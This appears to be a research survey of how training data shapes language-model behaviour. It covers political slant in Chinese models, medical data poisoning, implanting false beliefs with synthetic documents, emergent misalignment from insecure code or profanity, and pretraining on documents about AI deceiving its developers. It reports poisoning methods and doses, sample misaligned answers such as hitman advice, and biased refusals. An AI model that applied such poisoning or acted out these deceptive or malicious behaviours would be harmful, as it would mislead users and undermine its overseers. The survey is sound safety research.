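DeepSeek V4 Pro's strength on questions about China was about 40 times the average, so it would give a more favourable answer than an average competitor about 98% of the time ($40/41$).

Other Chinese models also repeat official claims in both languages. The Decoder reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested five of them on ten false claims from state-affiliated media. The models gave a wrong or evasive answer 60% of the time in English and 67% of the time in Mandarin.

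Among the newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions in at least one language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5%. In the original paper, the judge assessed refusals like any other answer, and they usually lost. The newer results exclude these questions. This avoids treating a refusal as criticism, but it may also remove the most sensitive questions, where answers could differ most between languages.

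The team also repeated the comparison of 37 countries, and *Cross-National Audit* reports that countries with less press freedom again received more favourable answers in their own languages. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a third of these questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%, so the models' results do not cover the same questions. *Memorization Evidence* notes that in the memorisation test the newer models could write up to 256 tokens and the older ones only 64, so their rates are not strictly comparable.

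### Tone, culture and the person asking

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to the Nature paper, but several other explanations could account for part of its results. One is that Chinese prose might be more positive in general than English prose. The audits mostly rule this out, since Chinese answers about Britain and the United States were not consistently more favourable. In the comparison of 37 countries, the link with press freedom also generally disappeared when the team asked about the United States or China instead of the country itself. The exception was that models were also somewhat more favourable to China in the languages of countries with little press freedom.

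Culture is harder to rule out as an explanation. People may write approvingly about their government because they support it, and a model would learn this even without officially scripted text. If patriotism alone were the cause, a similar effect should appear in every country, but it was absent where the press is free. Support for the government may vary with press freedom, however, partly because state media persuade people and partly because critics keep quiet. The scripted articles in the Llama experiment separate official wording from ordinary writing, but only for China and in a small model.

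A model may also adapt its answers to the person it thinks is asking, as in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment with conservative users. A question in Chinese suggests a Chinese user, and the audits cannot distinguish adaptation to that user from a slant learned from state media. The team could test for this by telling the model, in both languages, where the user lives.

The comparison between languages does not show whether the Chinese answers are too favourable or the English ones too critical. Human ratings of accuracy would help with factual questions, such as whether China has a multi-party system, but less with questions about whether someone was a great leader.

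### Does the slant come from post-training?

Post-training is the most serious rival explanation, because a company chooses it deliberately and discloses little about it. Bladon and Bent found preferences between countries after post-training, which fit this explanation. The largest change was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Its preference for China, measured in log-odds where 0 is neutral, rose from −0.15 in the base model to 2.91 in the finished one, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour ($e^{2.91}\approx 18$).

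The direction of the shift often matched the developer's home country. Post-training moved all three Western models away from China and three of the four Chinese models towards it, though only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. With seven models, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance one time in eight.

These results are compatible with Waight's because the two teams measured different things. Bladon and Bent used invented disputes, such as one over a shot-down aircraft, and left out Taiwan, Xinjiang and Tiananmen, where official Chinese positions are strongest. Waight's team asked for descriptions of real leaders and institutions.

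One of Bladon and Bent's results supports the idea that pretraining text matters. All seven base models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, before any post-training. The shift was small, between 0.06 and 0.32 for the five models with the most reliable readings, and post-training did not significantly increase it on average.

Post-training could also widen the gap between languages without any further influence from state media. If a Western company's post-training makes a model more critical of China, and most of that training is in English, the English answers may change more than the Chinese ones. The Llama experiment avoids this problem because every model received the same post-training, but the audits of commercial models do not.

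Refusals can also favour governments. A study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that major AI systems refuse more often to criticise restrictive governments and leaders (reported in Fortune, 2026). Cleaning the pretraining text would probably not change this, because developers mostly train models to refuse in post-training.

### Attempts to train the slant out

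If post-training can add a preference for a country, it should also be able to remove one. A simple instruction can already reduce it. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen 2.5 to answer as neutrally as possible, its preference for China fell by 56% on questions about which country had acted more justifiably, and by 36% on questions about which had acted less justifiably. Some of the preference remained, so it was more than a surface habit that an instruction could remove.

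Nous Research, an American AI company, retrained a Qwen model to align less with narratives the company associates with the Chinese state. EconoTimes reported in *Nous Research Reports Arete-27B Propaganda Measure at 1% After Training* (2026) that the resulting model, Arete-27B, scored 1% on the company's measure of propaganda, down from 22% before the training. If the measure is sound, the training removed nearly all of the slant it detects.

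The report gives no details of the questions or how the company decided that an answer was propaganda. A model could score well on such a measure by giving accurate answers, by avoiding the subject, or by learning to contradict Beijing on everything. Nous Research also wanted answers that reflect Western liberal norms rather than neutral ones, so the training may have replaced one political slant with another. Researchers could test this by asking Arete-27B and the original Qwen about Western governments as well as China's, in English and Chinese.

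## False medical claims and conflicting sources

Medical misinformation can hurt people who act on it, and toxicity filters miss most of it because it reads like ordinary health advice. Researchers have measured how little of it in the training data can change a model's answers, and what a model learns when training documents contradict each other.

### One token in 100,000

In the best-known medical experiment, Alber, Yang and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) replaced a small share of a popular training corpus with false medical claims and trained models on the result. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, in its summary *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), warns that even a small amount of such text can produce models that endanger patients.

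The smallest share of training tokens replaced with misinformation was 0.001%. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the team as reporting that harmful content rose by 4.8% when vaccine misinformation replaced 1 million of 100 billion tokens. This was 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each, or some 1,500 pages. Kowatek's blog post *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reports that over 7% of answers were harmful at this share and over 10% contained wrong information at ten times the share, so cutting the misinformation by 90% reduced bad answers by only about a third.

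If the 4.8% increase is in percentage points, the misinformation would have raised the share of harmful answers from a little over 2% to 7%. If the increase is relative, the share would have risen only from about 6.7% to 7%.

Expressing the misinformation as a share of the whole corpus also makes it look smaller, because nearly all of the 100 billion tokens had nothing to do with vaccines. On average, each of 60 medical topics appeared well over 200,000 times in the corpus, so 2,000 articles that each mention a typical topic once would add about one false mention for every hundred existing ones. Learning something from 1% of the text on a subject is less surprising than learning it from 0.001% of all text.

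The team estimates that the same share of the two trillion tokens used to train Llama 2 would be 40,000 articles. This assumes that the effect depends on the share of false text rather than the number of false articles. An experiment with one size of corpus cannot establish that.

### Medical exams and a knowledge graph

Standard medical benchmarks did not reveal the problem, according to NYU Langone Health, where the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann led the research. A medical exam covers so many subjects that errors in one may barely change the score. Suppose ten of an exam's 1,000 questions are about vaccines, and a model that used to answer all ten correctly now gets them all wrong. Its score falls by one percentage point, while sampling error on an exam of that length can be three points either way. A model can also choose the right option on an exam but add a false warning when it writes an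 answer to a patient.

A 2026 review, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, concludes that benchmark scores should not be the main evidence that a medical model is safe. General truthfulness tests are not an obvious substitute, because training on 4chan posts raised one model's TruthfulQA score and lowered another's.

Alber's team instead proposed checking a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The check can flag an answer that asserts a link missing from the graph. According to *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, a report on the technology site Hackster, this could catch about 90% of harmful content.

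That would be a large improvement, but the value of the check also depends on its false alarms. If 7% of answers are harmful and the check catches 90% of them, the harmful answers it misses make up 0.7% of all answers. If it also flagged 10% of the harmless answers, about three in five of its warnings would be wrong, because harmless answers are much more common. A graph also has to be kept up to date, because a true claim from last month's research can look the same as a false one if neither is in the graph.

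### False comparisons after post-training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether post-training removes errors a model learned earlier. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. Of these tokens, 0.1%, or 100 million, favoured one side in 100 comparisons. Fifty comparisons were between products, such as two brands of printer. The other fifty were factual, and the text always favoured the false claim, for instance that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest.

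All the models then received supervised fine-tuning and DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The team reworded the comparisons and checked whether each model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the opposite one. The models still favoured the planted answers more often than models trained without them, for both facts and products. The team found no significant difference on ordinary benchmarks.

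The same post-training did overwrite another planted behaviour, which was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests. This is likely because post-training included many examples of how to handle harmful requests and probably few or none about the height of Mont Blanc. If so, post-training corrects the errors its examples cover and leaves most others in place.

If Zhang and colleagues divided the text evenly, each comparison received about a million tokens, as much as the vaccine misinformation in Alber's smallest dose. They did not test smaller amounts for false beliefs. They also measured a preference between two given answers, so their results do not show how often a user would see the error in a normal conversation.

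### How deeply a model holds a false fact

Researchers often call the answer a model consistently prefers its "belief". A model might repeat a false sentence it has seen many times but ignore it when solving a problem, or drop it when challenged. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested for this behavior with 24 false claims. For each claim, they took Llama 3.3 70B, already trained as an assistant, and trained it further on 40,000 artificial documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The artificial documents varied in form and included news articles and textbook passages.

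One claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F rather than 350°F. The researchers asked a model trained on this claim to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. For most of the 24 claims, the models used the false fact in such indirect tasks. When the researchers told a model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, its answers changed only slightly. The models also kept most of the false claims after a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions.

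Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce the share of false answers either. The team implanted six of the claims in Qwen3 32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and let it write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. In one case the model wrote that 350°F is common advice and still answered 450°F.

Models held false claims less firmly when the claims contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to hold that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, rather than the square, used the false law in physics problems but called it an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability that the original model assigned to a false claim predicted fairly well how firmly the trained model would hold it, with an $r^2$ near 0.6 on most tests. Plausible medical misinformation may therefore be harder to correct than obvious nonsense, though none of the claims the team describes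 in detail is about treatment.

The researchers also used linear probes, the simple classifiers of a model's activations that Li's team had used for toxicity, to look for a direction that separates implanted falsehoods from true statements. In an eight-billion-parameter model, the probes picked out most of the falsehoods. They failed on the most plausible ones, which were invented news events, including all of those set after the model's training data ended. A probe's success does not prove that the model represents a claim as false, because artificial documents differ from ordinary text in other ways. Slocum and colleagues found, for instance, that their documents used more words expressing surprise.

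The false answers usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. The two pretraining experiments used similar amounts, but here the documents came at the very end of training, when text tends to have more influence, so the amounts are only loosely comparable. The reported rates may also be somewhat too high because a language model judged the answers and the team excluded those it labeled ambiguous.

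### Repetition

The artificial documents about a cake's temperature all agreed with one another, but on the web, false claims appear alongside corrections. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka varied the balance between the two. They further pretrained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on passages about 52 simple facts, such as the capital of France. Some passages gave the right answer and others gave a plausible wrong one, such as Marseille.

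| Share of passages with the wrong answer | Share of wrong answers after training |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

According to the paper's abstract, the figure is over 55% for every share of 50% or more, but in the detailed results it exceeds 55% only at the highest shares.

When trained on equal numbers of right and wrong passages, the models gave the wrong answer less than half the time. They had all learned the correct facts in their original pretraining, so this probably reflects earlier knowledge rather than an ability to recognise truth. A model typically kept its original answer through many training steps and then switched within a short period.

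More contradictory text did not make the models' answers more hesitant. About 25% to 35% of answers matched neither version, and that share hardly changed with the proportion of passages supporting each one. When a model stopped giving the right answer, it mostly gave the wrong one instead of expressing doubt.

Churina and colleagues found that concrete, well-known facts shifted more than specialised ones, whereas Slocum's team had trouble implanting claims that contradict basic knowledge. The results may differ because more depends on some facts than on others. A model can replace Paris with Marseille in one kind of sentence without changing the rest of its geography, but a different law of gravity conflicts with much of physics.

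These percentages are not comparable with Alber's because the new training text here was all about the 52 facts. False passages were therefore far more concentrated at 10% of this text than at 0.001% of a general corpus.

### Scattered errors and consistent ones

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch, so they had no earlier knowledge of the subject. The training data included each mathematics problem twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Correct and wrong solutions were therefore equally common, and they were written in the same style. The errors were random in one corpus, while in another every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

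A common way to test such a model is to compare the correct answer with one wrong answer and see which is more probable. This can make a model seem biased toward the truth when it only copies the frequencies in its training data. Suppose half of the training documents that state the product of 7 and 8 give 56, and the other half are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. A model that copies these frequencies gives 56 a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. The correct answer is then ten times as probable as any wrong answer it is compared with, although the wrong answers together are as probable as the correct one.

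Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong answers the errors could produce, and measured the correct answer's share of the total:

$$\frac{c}{c + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}$$

Here $c$ is the probability of the correct answer, and $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the probabilities of the $n$ possible wrong ones.

A model that only copies frequencies scores 50%. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, a modest preference for the correct solution. The usual comparison with one wrong answer favoured the correct solution in 87.4% of cases. With a consistent false rule, the same model scored 48.8%, falling just below 50% mostly because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. Models with up to three billion parameters showed the same difference between random errors and a consistent false rule.

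Scattered errors affect a person using the model less than one might expect from the 59%. The model usually writes its most probable answer, which can be the correct one simply because the errors are split among different wrong answers. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote out their own solutions, 52.8% were correct after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with the consistent rule.

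When the errors were consistent, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons if 60% of the text was false, and in 90% if 80% was false. When the errors were random and each correct solution came with four wrong ones, the correct solution's share was 36.1%, above the 20% expected if the models had only copied the frequencies in the text.

One exception to this contrast, which Krestnikov cannot fully explain, is a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution. Under that rule, the correct answer's share was 55.6%. The models are also small and the problems artificial. But the results suggest why organised misinformation could affect a model more than ordinary mistakes do. A thousand articles blaming a vaccine for the same disease all support one false claim, whereas typing errors in drug doses produce many different wrong numbers.

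Slocum's experiments also suggest that consistency matters. The team started with poor documents and had a language model revise them in different ways. Making the documents agree more closely with one another, or state the false claim more directly, strengthened the trained model's belief considerably, while making them look more realistic had much less effect. Paraphrases of a single text were about as effective as varied documents when the team asked about the claim directly, but much less effective when a task depended on it indirectly.

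### Learning which sources are accurate

People settle many disagreements by considering the source. A language model could in principle do the same, because web text often names its source. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested this with Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, using facts about 4,000 famous people.

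The researchers replaced people's names with meaningless aliases. Each definition linked an alias to a person, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra, and began with one of two random strings of letters that stood for its source. The training text also included separate questions and answers, such as one stating that xyz was a queen. These agreed with the definitions from one source but never with those from the other. The researchers then trained the model on new definitions from both sources, with no questions to show which were right.

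The model later answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions came from the previously accurate source. The strings had no inherent meaning, so the model must have learned the difference from the first stage of training. The effect was small but held across 20 runs, and it became noticeable in models of about one billion parameters. The team reproduced it with other models, including Llama 2 7B.

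When each source was accurate half the time, the model did not distinguish between them. When the good source was accurate 95% of the time, the model relied more on the source's label than on whether a definition agreed with the other evidence. If that also happens with real text, a model would learn a medical journal's occasional mistakes more readily than correct statements from a disreputable site. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise a related risk, that a model could treat conspiracy theories as reliable because so many documents support one another.

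One exception was that models asked directly for the name behind an alias did better with definitions from a completely new source than with those from the proven one. The team could not explain this, though the proven source did better when they combined the two stages of training.

Evidence from more realistic text is weaker. Slocum's team rewrote their false documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, but the choice of source made no clear difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the false beliefs on some tests. This roughly agrees with *Formality is Favored* (2024), which, in Krestnikov's summary, found that models facing conflicting texts follow the more formal and better-written one. Models may respond more to an authoritative style than to a named authority, which would be a problem in medicine, where false claims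 often imitate scientific writing.

These results are compatible if a model has to learn a source's reliability from examples. In the alias experiment, the source's label predicted the answers perfectly. In Slocum's experiment, every document supported the same claim whatever institution it cited, so the institutions' names did not help the model predict anything.

### Junk text and source names

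Naming sources may also help a model retain more. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated how many bits of factual knowledge a model can store by training models on biographies of invented people with random birthdays, universities and employers. Models stored about two bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times, and about one bit after 100 times.

The researchers then mixed in junk: biographies of so many other invented people that most appeared no more than once. Junk made up seven-eighths of the tokens, and useful biographies made up the rest. The table compares these models' capacity for useful facts with that of models trained on each fact 100 times without junk.

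| Junk text | Times each useful fact appeared | Useful documents marked? | Loss of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random biographies | 100 | No | 20-fold |
| Random biographies | 300 | No | 3-fold |
| Random biographies | 600 | No | 1.5-fold |
| Random biographies | 1,000 | No | 1.3-fold |
| Random biographies | 100 | Yes | 2-fold |
| Random biographies | 300 | Yes | None |
| Highly repetitive biographies | 100 | No | None |

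A 20-fold loss would leave a model with 100 million parameters about 5 million bits of useful knowledge instead of 100 million. The useful facts appeared in training just as often in both cases, so the junk must have interfered with learning them. Every useful document was marked with a single special token at the start. The models learned to prioritize the text after this token without any explanation of what it meant.

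Allen-Zhu and Li compare the mark to putting "wikipedia.org" at the start of each Wikipedia article, and suggest that developers add a domain name to every document. This would take little effort, and nobody would have to decide which sites are good. But Allen-Zhu and Li tested only one mark, which identified useful text without error, whereas there are millions of real domain names and many sites publish both careful and careless pages. Developers have also tried labelling documents for toxicity, which requires judging the text rather than recording its source.

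The junk in this experiment, which was not false and contradicted nothing, did harm because it was random and almost never repeated, like product serial numbers. Misinformation, by contrast, often consists of a few claims repeated many times. The table suggests that such repetition would take up little of a model's capacity, but a model learns repeated claims especially well. A source name would not solve that problem by itself. The mark identified text whose facts recur, and a site that repeats the same false claim on every page also fits that description.

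### Questions on which experts disagree

All these experiments tested claims for which the correct answer was known. Vaccine misinformation is false, and so is the claim that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. Many medical questions have no settled answer, such as when healthy people should begin routine screening for a particular cancer. Informed doctors can disagree because the studies conflict, or because they differ in how they weigh the benefit of early diagnosis against the harm of false alarms. A good answer would describe the disagreement and the evidence on each side.

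There is very little evidence on how training text affects answers to such questions. None of the experiments above varied the balance of expert opinion in a corpus and then checked whether a model described the dispute fairly. Krestnikov lists "competing real-world knowledge systems" among the questions his work leaves open. The political experiments are more relevant, since people disagree about taxes without either side being simply wrong, but they measured which way a model leans, not how well it represents a scientific debate.

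Krestnikov's results on false claims suggest that a model trained on two conflicting schools of medicine might favour whichever has more text. Each school is internally consistent, like the correct and false rules in his experiment, where the set of rules with 60% of the text won 72% of the comparisons. The number of documents is a poor guide to expert opinion, because a treatment that sells well can generate thousands of web pages while the doubts about it appear in a few journal articles.

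Churina's models, trained on text evenly divided between two answers, mostly gave one definite answer or the other. The risk with a question like the capital of France is that the answer is wrong, but a definite answer about a disputed treatment would mislead a patient whichever side it took. Post-training could teach a model to mention both sides, but the model would still need to have learned which questions are really in dispute. A knowledge graph would help little unless it recorded disagreements as well as facts.

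## Profanity, and unfavourable writing about AI

Training a model on false claims about oven temperatures makes its baking advice worse, but there is no obvious reason for it to make the model cruel. Some narrow training, however, does change a model's behaviour on subjects that the training text never mentioned, as if the model had taken on another character. Training on assistant answers that contain swearing and training on documents about the conduct of AI systems both seem able to cause such a change.

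### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case involves computer code. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it advised a user who was tired of her husband to hire a hitman. The team call this emergent misalignment.

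The researchers measured misalignment by asking eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o rated each answer for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original never did. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%. Because the questions were selected for this test, these rates don't show how often the models would give misaligned answers in everyday use.

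Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The flawed code alone therefore cannot be the cause, and Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the answers imply. They also found the effect in a base model, so it does not depend on post-training.

### Personas inside the model

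OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) explains the effect in terms of "personas", or types of people that a model can act like. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of writers and fictional characters, some of them malicious. A simplified way to write this is

$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_k w_k \, p_k(a \mid q)$$

Here $p_k(a \mid q)$ is the probability that character $k$ would give answer $a$ to question $q$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that character in the model. Fine-tuning raises the weights of the characters most likely to have written the training answers. The same weights apply to every question, so training on code can change the model's answers about marriage. The formula is only an analogy, because a real network contains no such list of weights.

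The persona explanation accounts for the control in which the user asked for insecure code, because someone who writes flawed code for a class need not be malicious. It is less clear why the other models became malicious rather than incompetent, since a careless programmer would also write insecure code.

The main evidence comes from the model's activations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into a very large number of directions called features. Only a few are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable theme.

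One feature that became more active after fine-tuning responds most strongly, in pretraining text, to quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o toward this "toxic persona" feature produced misaligned answers, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. Several other influential features concerned sarcasm and were more active after training on obviously wrong advice. Training on subtly wrong advice instead activated a feature for understatement, so different kinds of bad text can bring out different characters.

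*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a more direct test on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers identified a small set of persona directions in the model before fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

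Fine-tuning may do more than shift a model towards a darker character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that it also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent.

### Two thousand answers rewritten with swearing

In the LessWrong forum post *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* (2025), the pseudonymous researcher megasilverfist tested the effects of training on profanity. Unlike insecure code and bad medical advice, which can hurt people, this text breaks a social rule without doing harm.

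The researcher asked Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model to discuss topics chosen at random from Wikipedia article titles. Another model then rewrote the answers with frequent swearing, under instructions to keep the facts and advice. Some rewrites had problems besides swearing, so two models screened them for faults such as hostility towards the reader, insults to a culture or invented facts. The researcher kept only the answers that both models approved. The screening also removed many acceptable answers and left about 2,000. The researcher read 30 of these and found them satisfactory.

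megasilverfist fine-tuned one copy of Llama on the profane answers and another on the original polite ones. The polite set included every original answer, even those whose profane versions had failed the screening, so the two sets differed in size and topics as well as in swearing. megasilverfist doubts that the differences in size and topics mattered much. Both copies then answered the questions from the insecure-code experiment.

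The profane model swore constantly and was less coherent, but most of its answers were not malicious. When asked for one wish, its answers included a body to experience the physical world and a conversation about the television series *Breaking Bad*. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it often proposed far-left policies, such as a global minimum wage and extreme wealth redistribution, and argued for them by citing their benefits. These answers are unusual for a commercial assistant, but some people sincerely hold such views.

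In one of the worse answers, the model spoke as a man who wanted the user to track down a woman who had left him. The profane model seemed to have taken on the character of someone who swears a lot, and megasilverfist thought even its harmful answers resembled the behaviour of an unpleasant person rather than the "cartoonishly evil" behaviour seen after training on insecure code.

*Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* describes a similar experiment with harmless answers about excrement. Training on them produced more emergent misalignment than training on ordinary answers, which suggests that harmless taboos other than swearing can also have this effect.

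### A judge that dislikes swearing

The apparent amount of misalignment depends heavily on how the answers are judged. In a trial run of 200 answers, the original judging method gave low marks to profane answers that megasilverfist considered harmless. Megasilverfist then switched to another judge model and told it not to count profanity or informal language as misalignment. In a check on 500 training answers, this reduced the bias but did not remove it, and gruff or cheeky answers still lost marks.

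In one case, a user said they were bored, and the profane model asked crudely whether the trouble was a job or a relationship. The judge gave this answer 0 out of 100, the score for total misalignment.

The researcher then read the 75 answers with the worst ratings and classed 10 as clearly malicious and 2 as merely selfish. Counting all 75 as misaligned would have overstated the problem about sixfold. The 75 were not a random sample, so 10 out of 75 does not estimate how often the model gives malicious answers. The polite copy gave no malicious answers, so some of the effect is probably real. But the title's claim that profanity causes emergent misalignment is true only in a weak sense. Wang's team count an answer as misaligned only if it shows malice or promotes illegal or unethical acts, and most of the profane model's answers would not meet that definition.

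The human ratings could also be biased, because the person who designed the experiment made them, with relatives checking ten, and the swearing revealed which model had written an answer. A better test would have another model remove the swearing before anyone rates the answers. Adding swearing to the polite copy's answers would show how many marks the judge deducts for style alone.

The same bias could affect other ways of speaking. *megasilverfist's shortform*, a page of research notes, describes plans to fine-tune models on African American English and on autistic styles of communication. Toxicity classifiers already misclassify African American English as abuse, and a judge model with the same flaw would score a change of dialect as if the model's character had changed.

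### Documents about good and bad AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues tested whether an assistant can learn a character from what other people write about AI, as well as from its own answers. Web text contains many stories and warnings about machines that deceive people or seize power. A model that learns to expect this of AIs might behave the same way when told it is one. The team call this effect self-fulfilling misalignment.

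The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens that included longer and better documents. For one model, they used a list of keywords to remove most writing about AI. This cut about 9% of the documents, including many about ordinary machine learning, so they repeated other documents to keep the total the same. For other models, they left the web text unfiltered and added artificial documents about AI systems in difficult situations. In one set, the AI chose a harmful action, such as deceiving its developers, while in the other it behaved well, often after considering the harmful option. These documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction, and made up about 1% of the training text.

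To test the models, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable and one harmful action. One question is whether an AI that designs its successor would make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. Articles and podcasts were the source of 2,671 questions. The artificial documents covered the situations in these questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action, in percent.

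| Change to the training text | Base model, articles | Base model, textbooks | After post-training, articles | After post-training, textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 29.2 |
| Most writing about AI removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Misbehaving AI added throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 19.0 |
| Misbehaving AI added at the end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 | 39.0 |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
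| Well-behaved AI added at the end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 12.6 |

In the base models, documents about well-behaved AI had by far the clearest effect, which extended to the textbook questions. Documents about misbehaving AI had little effect when spread throughout training, raising the rate by six points on the questions they covered and hardly at all on the others. Adding 500 million tokens of such documents in a short final stage had a large effect.

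The unaltered model's rate of 44.7% is close to the 50% that guessing would give. The team asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would also score exactly 50%. The unaltered model had the strongest bias towards choosing by position. Some of the gap between it and the model trained without writing about AI may therefore reflect this bias rather than anything it had learned about AI. Guessing cannot explain rates near 1% or above 70%.

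In a separate comparison, the team used fiction instead, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a kind and steadfast AI companion. These stories improved the models' choices much less. The successful documents described the situations in the test, while the stories used many tokens for plot and scenery. Favourable mentions of AI in general may therefore have little effect.

### What post-training left

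All the models then received the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO. The model whose earlier training included documents about well-behaved AI throughout still chose harmful actions much less often than the unaltered one (13.2% of the time compared with 34.9%). Instructing the models to be helpful, honest and harmless lowered these rates to 9.3% and 33.5%.

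As with the 4chan posts, post-training reversed the effect of the documents about misbehaving AI, but only when those documents had been present throughout. The models trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose harmful actions more often after post-training than before. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety examples in the post-training data, which were mostly about toxic or dangerous requests from users rather than AI systems that seek power.

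The differences persisted after another 728 million tokens of training on code and multiple-choice questions, but they did not protect against emergent misalignment. All four main models became broadly misaligned when the team fine-tuned them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and no pretraining mixture was consistently better than the others.

General ability fell slightly. After post-training, the unaltered model averaged 49% over seven tests, and the model with documents about well-behaved AI throughout averaged 45%. The model with documents about misbehaving AI throughout averaged 46%, so the favourable content does not seem to have caused the drop. Both altered models lost more than ten points on a test of everyday physics, but their MMLU scores fell only from 53% to 51%. Since the team trained each model once, they could not say how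 much of this was chance.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* follows up on this work. In most settings, documents about misaligned AI improved behaviour as much as documents about aligned AI did. This is hard to explain if models simply copy the AI systems they read about. It fits better with the idea that both kinds of document teach a model what the choice is about, and that later training determines which option it chooses.

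### An assistant's answers and other people's writing

The profanity experiment used far less text than Tice's. If its answers averaged 300 tokens, the profane data came to about 600,000 tokens, compared with 5.5 billion tokens of artificial documents for each model trained on them throughout. Fine-tuning trains the assistant's replies directly, whereas a news article about an AI affects them only if the model connects that AI with the assistant.

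Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested the two kinds of training against each other in models with up to 110 billion parameters. They used an invented world in which a dispatcher chooses ships for trading runs. They continued one model's pretraining on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, even when this costs more. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest choice was also the one the charter required. When the cheapest choice later conflicted with the charter, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the examples with ones that prioritised profit, that rate fell to 13%.

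A few demonstrations of the assistant's own behaviour had more effect than a large library of documents. The retrained model endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. If real assistants behave the same way, asking a model about its values would not reveal such a change.

The persona explanation also has to account for the difference between human and artificial text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web pages for those that activate the features behind emergent misalignment. They found blogs on politics and morality, descriptions of villains, and accounts of domination and abuse. Fine-tuning models on cleaned-up versions of these pages, presented as an assistant's replies, produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and in that case about a third of all answers were incoherent.

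Training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote, inspired by the same pages, raised the rate to 10.4% in Google's Gemma 3 27B, with fewer than one answer in ten incoherent. Similar pairs inspired by random pages gave 4.0%, so the content of the pages mattered too. Each rate comes from 240 answers, so the sampling error on 10.4% is nearly four points either way, but the difference between the two kinds of page also held across models and training settings.

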